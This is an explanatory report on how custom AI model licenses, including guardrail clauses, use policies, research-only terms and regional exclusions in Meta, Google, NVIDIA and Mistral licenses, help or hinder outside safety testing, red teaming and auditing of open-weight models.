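# Custom AI Model Licenses and Their Effect on Accountability, Auditing and Safety Research

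## What is a model license, and why are there so many?

A model license is the set of legal terms under which an AI developer lets other people download, use, change and share a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers use a standard software license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These are called permissive licenses because they allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the legal notices. Other developers write a custom license, often listing things users may not do. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 162 license types.

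Anyone who tests models from outside the companies that build them has to deal with this variety of licenses. These outside testers are called third-party evaluators when they test a model and report on it. Red teaming is a more hostile kind of testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a weapon, so that somebody can fix the weakness. Academic safety researchers do both, and they often need to change the model as well, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on new data to change its behavior. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers merged and compressed versions. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to see whether it still refuses harmful requests, then posts the altered copy so that others can check, has used nearly every right that a model license can grant or withhold.

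### What a release contains, and why software licenses fit it badly

Software licenses were developed for source code, but a model release can include much more. *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) lists code, architecture (the model's layout), training data, weights, documentation and evaluation protocols among the possible parts. Copyright, database rights and trade secret protection can all apply to these parts, in ways that vary by country.

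Few developers release the whole bundle. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever its license allows, and most models called open are open only in this sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data expected by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

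A software license is an awkward fit even for the weights alone. Open-source licenses are copyright licenses, and Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, doubt that copyright covers weights at all. Courts accepted long ago that it covers source code, but copyright requires a human author, and a training run sets the values of the weights. No court has settled whether weights qualify. If they don't, a developer who wants to restrict users probably has to rely on a contract, which someone has to accept.

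Derivative works are also much harder to define for models than for programs. Programmers have a fairly good idea of what it means to modify a program or link two together. But suppose someone trains a second model on the answers of a first, a technique known as distillation. The second model contains none of the first's weights, so it is unclear whether it counts as a derivative. The MIT license, a few sentences about "the Software", doesn't cover this case. Under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, the second model is a derivative if the aim was to make it perform similarly to the first. Google used almost the same definition for its Gemma models. Some of the extra length in custom licenses therefore comes from drafters trying to settle questions that older licenses didn't address.

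A developer can license only the rights it has. Chae and colleagues point out that the owner of a book or photograph in the training set may have a claim even if the developer releases the weights under a permissive license.

### License, use policy and terms of service

People often say "license" for several different documents. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is a true model license. It grants a free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the Llama 4 models, but requires anyone who distributes them, or a product containing them, to display the words "Built with Llama".

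An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans many uses, including connecting the model to tools designed to produce unlawful content. Meta publishes the policy on a separate page, but the license incorporates it by reference, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the license.

Other usage policies are separate from the license. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues found no mention of the policy in the model cards, the pages describing each model. They argue that Apache's broad grant of rights leaves no legal room for such a policy and would often override one. Even a careful researcher who reads the model card and the license could easily miss the policy.

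Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a hosted model, which runs only on its provider's machines and which outsiders reach through a website or programming interface. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025). A term that limits what people may train on a model's outputs is an output clause, and model licenses can contain one too.

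Terms of service are much easier to enforce than a license on downloaded weights. A provider that suspects a breach of its terms can close the account the same day, while a developer whose weights are already on someone else's computer mostly has to threaten legal action.

### How developers came to write their own licenses

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal of Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) to 2018. The RAIL initiative says it was founded in 2019, and its *Responsible AI Source Code License* is dated February 12, 2019. Both dates fit VentureBeat's report on the launch, which described most of a year of talks between the founders and Christopher Hines, the patent lawyer who wrote the first two licenses. The founders included researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM. One of them, Danish Contractor,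 complained that ethical guidelines were legally "fruitless", and Hines expected the licenses to be challenged in court.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), first posted in 2020 and presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in 2022, made the full argument. It said that researchers are under pressure to share code and models, but that sharing usually means giving up any say over how others use them. Some developers had responded by holding work back, as OpenAI did when it first published only a small version of its language model GPT-2. A license with behavioral-use clauses, which forbid named uses such as surveillance or disinformation, looked like a way to share work and still object to particular uses.

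To show that the idea was practical, Contractor and colleagues turned existing documents into clauses. In one example, a weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States and made very poor forecasts for other places, so the matching clause forbids using it to predict weather anywhere else. They also adapted Apache 2.0 into a sample license with a slot for more restrictions. They warned that if everybody customized heavily, the resulting licenses could confuse users and send them to their lawyers. They hoped that shared libraries of clauses and community standards would prevent this.

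BLOOM, built by a large research collaboration, was the first prominent language model to use the approach. BigScience (2022) had licensed the resources for developing BLOOM under Apache 2.0 but wrote a RAIL for the model itself, dated May 19, 2022. Stable Diffusion followed in August with a license adapted from BLOOM's. The Stable Diffusion license bans uses including giving medical advice, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. A user may change the model and release the new version on different terms, even commercially, but the terms for every copy and derivative must include the same bans.

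A license that restricts how a model may be used is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids discrimination against any field of endeavor. The same issue arose earlier with the license for JSON, a common data format. That license is otherwise permissive but says the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil," a sentence usually read as enough to disqualify it. Contractor and colleagues discussed this example and conceded that most users could probably persuade themselves they were not doing evil.

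The RAIL initiative responded by defining when a license can carry the prefix "Open" in its naming scheme. The model must be free of charge, and users must be allowed to pass it on under terms of their choosing, as long as the use restrictions stay attached. This is clear enough, but it gives "open" a second meaning and does not settle the disagreement. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's own site, was more welcoming than the Open Source Definition. It suggested asking whether the old frameworks need revisiting and whether responsible licensing might count as a kind of openness.

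Leigh Dodds's blog post *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) raises a more practical worry, that bad actors will ignore a license while a badly phrased restriction may put off people with good purposes. It is also unclear who decides what counts as "untrustworthy information", a phrase from one of the sample clauses. For safety research this is the more serious objection, because red-teamers produce harmful material on purpose and tend to have employers who read the license.

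### What companies wanted from a license

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 for research only. According to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, Llama 2 followed in July under a "community license" that allowed commercial use. Google launched Gemma in 2024 with its own terms and a separate list of prohibited uses. Both companies borrowed the behavioral-use clauses of the RAILs and added terms that had little to do with preventing harm.

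The clearest case is a threshold in the Llama 2 license. Any organization whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) noted that this seemed at odds with the altruistic tone of the announcement. The license also barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2 or its outputs. Both terms look more like protection against competitors than safety measures, since neither depends on whether a use is dangerous. By Llama 4, Meta had kept the threshold but replaced the output ban with a requirement that any distributed model trained on Llama's outputs have a name that starts with "Llama".

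Limiting liability is a motive that people mention often, and I would give it less weight as an explanation for custom licenses.

Permissive licenses disclaim warranties and liability for damages, so a developer who wants only those protections can use Apache 2.0. Meta's Llama 4 license also requires users to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses if a third party brings a claim over their use or distribution of the model. The Stable Diffusion license requires this only of people who offer their own warranties when they pass the model on. This difference could matter to a university that plans to publish a deliberately weakened copy of a model.

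There is little evidence from developers themselves. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released models or software under responsible AI licenses. The interviewees said they wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, and that standard licenses did not quite match their mission. One, a roboticist, wanted a ban on destroying people or property, which other licenses lacked. Another had kept the standard text because users would struggle to tell one license from another. Four people who had all chosen such licenses cannot speak for the companies behind Llama and Gemma, but their answers suggest that some of the variety came from sincere attempts to fit a license to a particular technology.

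White offers a more mundane explanation, that developers had no good standard license for models and drafted their own to be safe. White works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes its own standard license and so has an interest in this explanation. Still, recent events lend it some support. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives clarity about developers' rights as one of the reasons. Meta chose the same license for Muse Glimmer that August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). But Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still govern the earlier Gemma models, so a researcher comparing a new model with its predecessors has to follow both sets of terms.

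### Number, strictness and access

Three different obstacles can stall outside research on a model, and they need different remedies, but people tend to blame "licensing" in general.

One problem is the number of licenses. Each unfamiliar license takes time to read, may require a lawyer, and may conflict with others. Someone testing a hundred models under a hundred differently worded permissive licenses would face this burden even though the licenses would forbid almost nothing. A shared standard text would remove most of it.

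The strictness of particular clauses is a separate matter from the number of licenses. If every developer adopted the same license, and it allowed research but banned the distribution of derivative models, researchers would have only one text to read but still could not post a fine-tuned copy. Strictness can also vary within a family of licenses. According to the RAIL initiative, the RAIL family includes some licenses that permit only research and others that allow free commercial use. The remedy for an overly strict clause is to rewrite it or grant an exception.

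Changing a license's wording does not let outsiders inspect or fine-tune a hosted model's weights if the provider withholds them. Lack of access can be a problem even under a permissive license. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, praised Muse Glimmer's license but noted that Meta had released only the weights. Outsiders therefore cannot search the training data for the source of a dangerous ability, even with every permission Apache 2.0 can give.

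Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the license for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. The weights are available for download, so a tester in Paris is blocked by a single strict clause rather than by lack of access. Meta could delete that clause without releasing anything new.

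## How varied are the licenses in use today?

Most models on Hugging Face have no stated license, and most of the rest use one of two standard software licenses. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, scanned the roughly 2.9 million models on the site in spring 2026 for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* and found that almost 70% had no license. Of the nearly one million models that had one, more than two thirds used a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Apache 2.0 was the most common, with about 2.5 times as many models as the second-place MIT license. The OpenRAIL family, which bans specific uses, came third.

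The approved group is a little wider than the permissive licenses because it also includes licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. RedMonk thinks the figures may understate developers' preference for permissive terms, since the OpenRAIL licenses are largely similar in spirit. That reading is generous from the perspective of red-teamers, who have to check every use that an OpenRAIL license bans.

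*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 license types on the same site. That total is consistent with these figures because it gives a license used on one model the same weight as a license used on hundreds of thousands. RedMonk noted that some of the rarer licenses are amateur work.

In a smaller 2025 study, Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University, worked with the Open Source Initiative to find out what developers mean when they call a model open. He searched Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their name or metadata and got 20,069 results. The license was unknown for 58% of them, while Apache 2.0 covered 23.4% and MIT 5.4%. The ten most common labels covered about 90% of the models that had any label.

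Four of those ten labels belonged to Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. Meta issues a new license with each version, so each update adds another label. The licenses share much of their text, but a careful reader still has to look for the differences.

In the talk published as the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Toscano acknowledged that the search had pulled in models that didn't belong. He also described the sample as about a tenth of the site, but it was probably closer to one percent, since RedMonk found 2.9 million models only months later.

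### The most downloaded models

Safety researchers mostly test widely used models, and few need a random sample of all three million. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads.

Chae and colleagues recorded the model card, license and any acceptable use policy for each of the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. They found an explicit license for 425 of the models (85.0%). By their count, 307 of the 500 (61.4%) had a permissive license, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

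Another 17.8% had a customized license that included use restrictions, such as the Llama license, DeepSeek's own agreement or a RAIL. Chae and colleagues put Gemma models, 3.4% of the sample, in a separate group because Google publishes their use policy separately from the license. That leaves about a dozen models with other terms, including modified versions of the MIT license.

The samples differ greatly in how many models lack a license, but they agree closely about the rest:

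| Count | Models covered | No license stated | Standard licenses, as a share of models with a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk, spring 2026 | About 2.9 million, the whole site | Almost 70% | Over two thirds (any license approved by the Open Source Initiative) |
| Open Source Initiative, 2025 | 20,069 with "open" in the name or metadata | 58% | About 69% (Apache 2.0 and MIT only) |
| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | 15% | About 67% (Apache 2.0 and MIT only) |

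MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a company blog post, provides a rough cross-check. It classified 71.5% of the 1,000 most-downloaded models as permissively licensed, with Apache 2.0 alone covering 49% of the models. The permissive share is ten points higher than the one Chae and colleagues found. The gap could come from the larger sample, the date, or a looser definition of "permissive."

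So licensing can be fairly simple for most users even though many licenses exist. A tester who has read Apache 2.0 and MIT has covered 286 of the 500 most popular models. The number of licenses is a modest burden for someone who tests well-known models one at a time, but a much heavier one for someone who studies less popular fine-tuned copies, for which most uploaders give no terms.

A blank license field does not give permission to use a model. If copyright applies to a work, by default nobody else may copy or change it without the owner's consent. Whether copyright applies to weights is unsettled, so the legal position of an unlicensed model is uncertain. Toscano could not tell whether uploaders leave the field blank by accident or on purpose. RedMonk noted that most projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, have historically had no license either, which makes carelessness the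 more likely explanation.

A blank license field is also misleading in many cases. Toscano found that the overwhelming majority of the models in his sample were based on other, larger models. If someone fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result without a license, Meta's terms still apply to it.

### What a label can hide

These counts all depend on labels that uploaders choose, and nobody checks most of those labels. RedMonk gives the example of models that carry an Apache license although their makers trained them using Llama. The makers cannot grant rights they never had, but a scan still records the models as Apache-licensed.

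The "unknown" license category can include models with strict custom licenses as well as models whose uploaders left the license field blank. Toscano's data include two models from xAI's official account, one under Apache 2.0 and one with an unknown license. The second must be Grok 2, because the same study quotes its custom license at length. That license is revocable, allows commercial use only by people who follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models.

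The label "other" causes a similar problem. Some models from Mistral and from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, use what they call a "Modified MIT License". RedMonk considers these projects neither MIT-licensed nor open source because of the modifications. Most are labeled "other", so they do not inflate the count of approved licenses, although RedMonk could not rule out exceptions.

Large developers' own licenses also tend to be labeled "Other." In Toscano's separate search of major developers' accounts, 110 of 362 Qwen models and 41 of 78 DeepSeek models had this label. Researchers who exclude the category as leftovers would miss a good part of what they set out to measure.

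Classifying the licenses requires judgment, even after a careful reading of each one. Chae and colleagues counted ten models under NVIDIA's own license as permissive, along with one under a license written for the Falcon 2 model. They classified Gemma separately from the custom licenses, although Google's terms for Gemma incorporate a use policy by reference, as Meta's license does for Llama. Licenses other than the standard permissive texts cover about 129 of the 500 models, or roughly a quarter. An unstated number of those models are under RAILs, which are license texts that several developers share.

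Chae and colleagues' decision to leave out Alibaba's separate usage policy for Qwen models affected their count even more. Those models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including the policy would have raised the share of models with a use policy from 21.2% to about 40%.

Labels don't record dates either. Toscano pointed out that acceptable use policies are often on a separate web page and can change. Two researchers who downloaded the same model a year apart may have the same license label but different lists of forbidden uses.

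In other ways, the licenses vary less than their number suggests. Chae and colleagues compared the use restrictions for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five cover illegal uses, harm or infringement of other people's rights, and deception or misinformation. Beyond these, DeepSeek's list includes military use, Gemma's covers sexually explicit material, and the Stable Diffusion license restricts medical and legal uses. The consequences of a breach also differ. Meta can end the license, while Google can restrict use of the model. Someone who has read one of these lists could guess most of the next, but would still have to read it to find the differences.

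### Which way developers are moving

Toscano concluded in 2025 that custom licenses were becoming more common, especially for large flagship models, but the study's monthly figures seem to contradict this, at least for the number of uploads.

The figures cover the five most common labels, with all Llama licenses grouped together. Among models released in 2024, they include 798 under a Llama license or "other" and 2,108 under Apache 2.0 or MIT. For the first nine months of 2025, the counts are 493 and 2,593. The number of Llama or "other" models for every hundred under Apache 2.0 or MIT therefore fell from about 38 in 2024 to about 19 in 2025. This is weak evidence, since the sample is noisy, "other" covers a mix of licenses and Gemma's license isn't in the top five. Still, a steady rise in custom licenses should have had some visible effect on these figures.

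Part of the shift comes from changes in which models people use. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and then widened their lead, and Chinese developers mostly choose generous terms. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's data, says that more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters use "relatively permissive" licenses, which allow further development and commercial use. That category may well include modified MIT texts that RedMonk would leave out.

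Alibaba's license choices for Qwen have an especially large effect because each one also sets the starting terms for thousands of derivative models. More than 170,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Qwen, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Alibaba has released Qwen models under both custom and standard licenses. Its custom Qwen license requires commercial users to request a separate license if their product has more than 100 million monthly users. In Toscano's 2025 count, 236 of Alibaba's 362 official Qwen models were labeled Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues found permissive licenses, mostly Apache 2.0, on the Qwen models among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. This is consistent with a move away from the custom license, but the most popular Qwen models may always have been the permissively licensed ones.

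Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, Google for Gemma 4 and Meta for Muse Glimmer. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed Meta's change, calling the new license "clean" and the old Llama licenses "janky". OpenAI had already chosen Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

DeepSeek is harder to classify. It released its full R1 reasoning model under the MIT license in January 2025, so Chae and colleagues are too broad when they write that it applies its own agreement, with a list of use restrictions, to all of its models except the distilled ones.

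xAI went the other way. It released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 in 2024 and then wrote a much stricter license for Grok 2. The terms for the main families look like this:

| Developer and family | Custom or modified terms | Standard terms | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama, Muse | Llama 2 to Llama 4, under a series of community licenses | Muse Glimmer, Apache 2.0 | Toward standard terms, with one family so far |
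| Google: Gemma | Models before Gemma 4, under the Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 4, Apache 2.0 | Toward standard terms |
| Alibaba: Qwen | Some models, under the Qwen license | Most models, Apache 2.0 | Probably toward standard terms |
| DeepSeek | Some models, under DeepSeek's own agreement | R1 and others, MIT | Toward standard terms |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss | None | Apache 2.0 | Standard from the start |
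| NVIDIA: Nemotron and others | Earlier models, under NVIDIA's own license | OpenMDW, announced for future releases in May 2026 | Toward standard terms |
| Mistral | Some models, under "Modified MIT" | Most models in the 2025 count, Apache 2.0 | Mixed |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi | Some models, under "Modified MIT" | | Custom terms in use |
| xAI: Grok | Grok 2, under xAI's own license | Grok-1, Apache 2.0 | Toward custom terms |

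OpenMDW, the license in NVIDIA's row, is a permissive license that the Linux Foundation wrote for models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the license's own website, counted 48 groups of model releases under it in August 2026, from 12 groups of publishers. Many more models use Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA's future releases should raise OpenMDW's count.

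The table does not show how licenses differ between models in the same family. Toscano found that every major developer in the study except OpenAI used both custom and standard licenses. These developers generally released their largest open model under a restrictive custom license and smaller or older ones under standard terms. This matters for safety research because the strongest open model is usually the one outside testers most want to examine.

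Some recent moves to Apache 2.0 fit the pattern better than the headlines suggest. Hugging Face describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Meta's larger Muse, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta designed it to run on a laptop. *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Meta promised the same day to release the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. The license on a model like Muse Spark 1.2 is a better test of Meta's intentions than the one on Muse Glimmer.

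Small models get the easiest terms elsewhere too. *Open source*, from the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI, lists several Apache 2.0 releases from around the start of December 2026. They include Mistral's Clipstral, a search model with 1.24 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite models for reading documents, the largest of which has 2 billion.

The same split may also appear in usage data. The Open Source Initiative found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI had an approved license. That is lower than the roughly two thirds in the broader counts, as expected if developers kept custom terms for their strongest models. But with only ten models, changing one license would move the figure by ten points. DeepSeek also released R1, its most prominent model at the time, under the MIT license, which is a clear exception to the pattern.

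Even if every developer chose Apache 2.0 tomorrow, the list of licenses in use would not get shorter, because a new license rarely covers older models, as was the case with Gemma. Toscano counted 70 models on Meta's official Llama account, none with a standard license.

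## Do licenses for downloadable models allow safety testing?

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses allow safety testing. They don't limit what testers may ask a model or how far they may retrain it, and anyone may publish the altered copy if they keep the legal notices. Custom licenses are harder to interpret. Several of the best-known ones forbid things that safety researchers do on purpose, and very few make an exception for research. Developers keep writing new ones. Amazon released its Ergo model under its own license on December 1, 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German news report, describes the license as more generous than its name suggests but not open source.

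The research that these licenses could restrict is ordinary safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, because people can tamper with the model after its release. It cites red teaming in which the best tamper-resistant methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts realistic red teaming among the benefits of open weights, since testers can use the same public tools as an attacker.

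Developers have a reason to object to some of this testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can undo a model's safety training or remove code meant to block harmful uses, and that both are much easier with open weights than with a closed model. A license can make either one a breach, though it can't physically stop anyone.

### Clauses against removing safeguards

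A guardrail clause forbids removing or weakening a model's safety features, or ends the license of anyone who does. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 bans any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". It also bans enabling "functionality disabled by Meta", so it could apply to a study of whether researchers can restore an ability that Meta trained out of the model. The policy bans helping others do these things too, so posting a weakened copy is riskier than keeping it in the lab.

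Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers the models before Gemma 4, bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". It also bans intentionally getting the model to act against the policy, which is close to a definition of red teaming. Because the ban on circumventing filters covers attempts, even a tester whose prompts all fail may have broken the terms.

Both clauses are items in longer lists, and the headings of those lists affect how the clauses can be read. Meta's heading is about violating the law or other people's rights, and Google's is about dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. A researcher's lawyer could reasonably argue that the items are only examples of what the heading describes, so they don't prohibit getting past a filter in order to report the weakness. The company's lawyer could reasonably reply that each item is a violation in itself.

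### How NVIDIA added a guardrail clause and dropped it again

The chipmaker NVIDIA also releases models, and it has rewritten its main model license several times since 2024. The date of the license determines whether a university team may fine-tune one of these models to see if its safety training survives and publish the altered copy so that others can check the result.

Under the June 14, 2024 version of the license, the team could do both, because NVIDIA let anyone create and distribute derivative models and prohibited only illegal uses. Two other terms have little to do with safety research. The license would end if the team sued anyone claiming that the model infringed a copyright or patent. NVIDIA could also update the terms to meet legal requirements, and users then had to accept the update or stop using the model.

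Under the April 28, 2025 version of NVIDIA's model license (NVIDIA, 2025), a user's rights would "automatically terminate" if they chose to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. The clause had no exception for research and applied even if the user meant no harm.

The license never defined "guardrail", so it is unclear whether the word covers safety training. The same sentence listed encryption and authentication, which are separate mechanisms that somebody switches on, and the clause mentioned a guardrail's "hyperparameter", which sounds like a setting on a filter. A tendency to refuse harmful requests, spread through billions of weights, doesn't much resemble either. But the license defined the model to include its learned weights, and trained refusals may be the only safety feature in a download. A university lawyer would probably assume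 that the clause covered them.

On that strict reading, whether the team breaks the license depends on the result of the experiment. The team keeps its license if the safety training survives, because it has not reduced the training's efficacy, and loses it if the training weakens. It could still publish the finding, since the clause did not restrict publication, but it would have no license to rerun the experiment for a reviewer or share the altered copy. A company that accidentally weakened the model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service would lose its license too.

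NVIDIA (2025) softened the clause in the October 24 version, so that users lost their rights only if they removed a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This helps a business that replaces the built-in filter with its own, but does little for the university team, which needs the model without its safeguards at least while it takes the measurement. The team could argue that keeping the model on a locked server counts as a similar guardrail, since the new definition of "Guardrail" included security and authentication mechanisms. That argument is reasonable while the model stays in the lab, although a login is not very similar to a refusal, but it fails once the team uploads the weakened copy for anyone to download.

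NVIDIA (2025) dropped the clause from the license it issued for its Nemotron models on December 15, and NVIDIA (2026) used nearly the same text for the broader Open Model Agreement of April 2, 2026. This license is irrevocable, has no list of forbidden uses, and gives NVIDIA no right to update the terms, though it still ends if the user brings a copyright or patent suit over the model or its outputs. Under these terms, the team can run its experiment and post the result.

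| Version | Weakening a guardrail | Later changes by NVIDIA | The university team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | No clause | To meet legal requirements | May run the test and share the copy |
| April 2025 | Ends the license | To meet legal requirements | May lose its license if the safety training weakens |
| October 2025 | Ends the license unless the user adds a similar guardrail | To meet legal requirements | Has an argument for the test, but hardly any for sharing the copy |
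| April 2026 | No clause | None | May run the test and share the copy |

All four versions also require users to indemnify NVIDIA, and Meta's Llama 4 license has the same requirement for Meta. Even under the 2026 agreement, a university that publishes a weakened copy of a model may have to cover NVIDIA's costs if someone misuses the copy and a victim sues NVIDIA.

The first three versions also share a title, "NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement". A researcher who sees only that name on a model page can't tell whether the guardrail clause applies. The 2026 agreement covers works that NVIDIA makes available under it, and nothing in the text extends it to earlier releases. Since then, NVIDIA (2026) has changed licenses again, releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra in June under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW license.

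Another NVIDIA license, the Community Model License (NVIDIA, 2025), is stricter than any of these. It forbids weakening the guardrails of derivative models as well as the originals. Any breach ends the license without notice. The user must then destroy every copy, including derivatives, and confirm this in writing if NVIDIA asks, so the university team would have to delete the evidence for its paper.

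### Clauses against particular uses

Guardrail clauses matter most to people who change a model, but behavioral-use clauses can also affect people who only send it prompts. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester usually has to ask it to, and Meta forbids using Llama 4 to "create, generate, or facilitate the creation of malicious code". This wording makes no exception for a tester who keeps the code secure and reports it to Meta.

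Other clauses leave more room for safety testing because they depend on a purpose or an effect. The Llama 4 policy puts disinformation under a heading about intentionally deceiving or misleading others. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that is meant to mislead people or does so. A researcher who generates fake news stories and shows them only to colleagues who know they are fake has not deceived anybody, but would have a harder time defending the malicious code.

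Google's policy for the older Gemma models includes both kinds of restriction. One item covers people who "generate and distribute content intended to misinform". A private test falls outside it because the tester neither distributes the content nor intends to misinform anyone. Another item bans generating content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly in connection with protected characteristics. This may cover testing for racial bias, since the tester is checking whether the model will produce such content.

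The Llama 4 policy bans connecting the model to tools "designed to generate unlawful content" or to software designed for harmful conduct. Automated red-teaming that follows the advice to use an attacker's tools could easily fall under this ban, because it applies based on what a tool was designed for, not how the tester uses it.

NVIDIA's use restrictions are much lighter. The 2025 versions of its Open Model License require users to follow *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a short NVIDIA page that encourages good practice and prohibits only illegal uses. A test that is lawful in the researcher's country should therefore be allowed. The guardrail clause was the main obstacle in those licenses, so removing it changed more for safety researchers than a longer set of changes to the use restrictions would have.

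### Research-only licenses and the paid auditor

A license for research only sounds like the natural one for outside testers. Whether they qualify depends on who pays them.

The research license of Mistral AI, a French developer, limits use to personal, scientific or academic research that is not "directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". It excludes use by company employees and contractors in their daily tasks, and any activity meant to earn revenue, "including but not limited to any testing or proof-of-concept". An auditor who charges a client for testing the model does not qualify, and neither does the safety team of another AI company.

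Many cases between the auditor and the unpaid academic are harder to judge. A professor with a grant from a bank that plans to use the model may have an indirect connection to the bank's business. A charity that tests models under a government contract earns revenue from testing, even if it makes no profit. Anyone in doubt can ask Mistral for a separate license, which the company may refuse at its sole discretion.

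Mistral's research license places few restrictions on people who qualify for it. It has no guardrail clause or list of forbidden uses, so the university team could remove a model's safety training and share the result, as long as everyone involved kept to research. The license can therefore give academics more freedom than Llama's, even though it excludes professional auditors and Llama's allows commercial use.

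Mistral's later licenses replaced the research limit with business tests. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) withholds all rights from anyone whose company or employer had revenue above $20 million in the previous month. This applies to derivative models too. The revenue limit would exclude staff at a large audit firm and perhaps at a large university. Many research universities exceed the equivalent annual revenue of $240 million, and the clause refers to the revenue of an "employer" without requiring the employer to be a business. Mistral presumably had corporate customers in mind, since it tells people over the limit to contact its sales department, but academic safety testers covered by the clause would still need to ask for permission.

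The license for Mistral Large 4, whose weights were released on October 29, 2026, is better for auditors. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), it allows anyone to use, change, retrain and share the model, commercially or not, and has no revenue threshold. However, businesses that sell access to models as a service need a separate license for every commercial use. An auditor should be allowed to test the model on its own machines, but might need a separate license to let clients probe a retrained copy online, because the license does not specify how much control over the inputs makes something a model service. KIberblick also reports that Mistral admits the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, which is a good reason to have it audited.

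NVIDIA also has a research license (NVIDIA, 2025). It allows internal scientific research and development, does not require the researcher to be non-commercial, and has no guardrail clause. But users may not distribute the model or any derivative. The university team could run its whole experiment and describe it in a paper, but it could not give other groups the altered copy to check.

NVIDIA's Software and Model Evaluation License, dated January 10, 2025, is the worst of these licenses for outside scrutiny. It gives users three months to test the material internally on NVIDIA hardware. They may not "disclose any evaluation or test results" without the company's written consent, and the confidentiality terms also cover benchmark results. An evaluator could therefore find a serious flaw and have no right to tell the public. NVIDIA also receives permanent rights to use and sell any derivative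 model the tester makes. A company that wants a private trial before buying may find these terms reasonable, but they are unsuitable for an independent audit. The license covers only material that NVIDIA delivers under it, not the company's open releases, so it probably affects few academics.

### Who is excluded by location?

Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction applies whatever the type of test, so a tester domiciled in Madrid is excluded even if they only want to send text to the model. A French citizen who has settled in Boston is not excluded, because the restriction on individuals depends on domicile rather than nationality.

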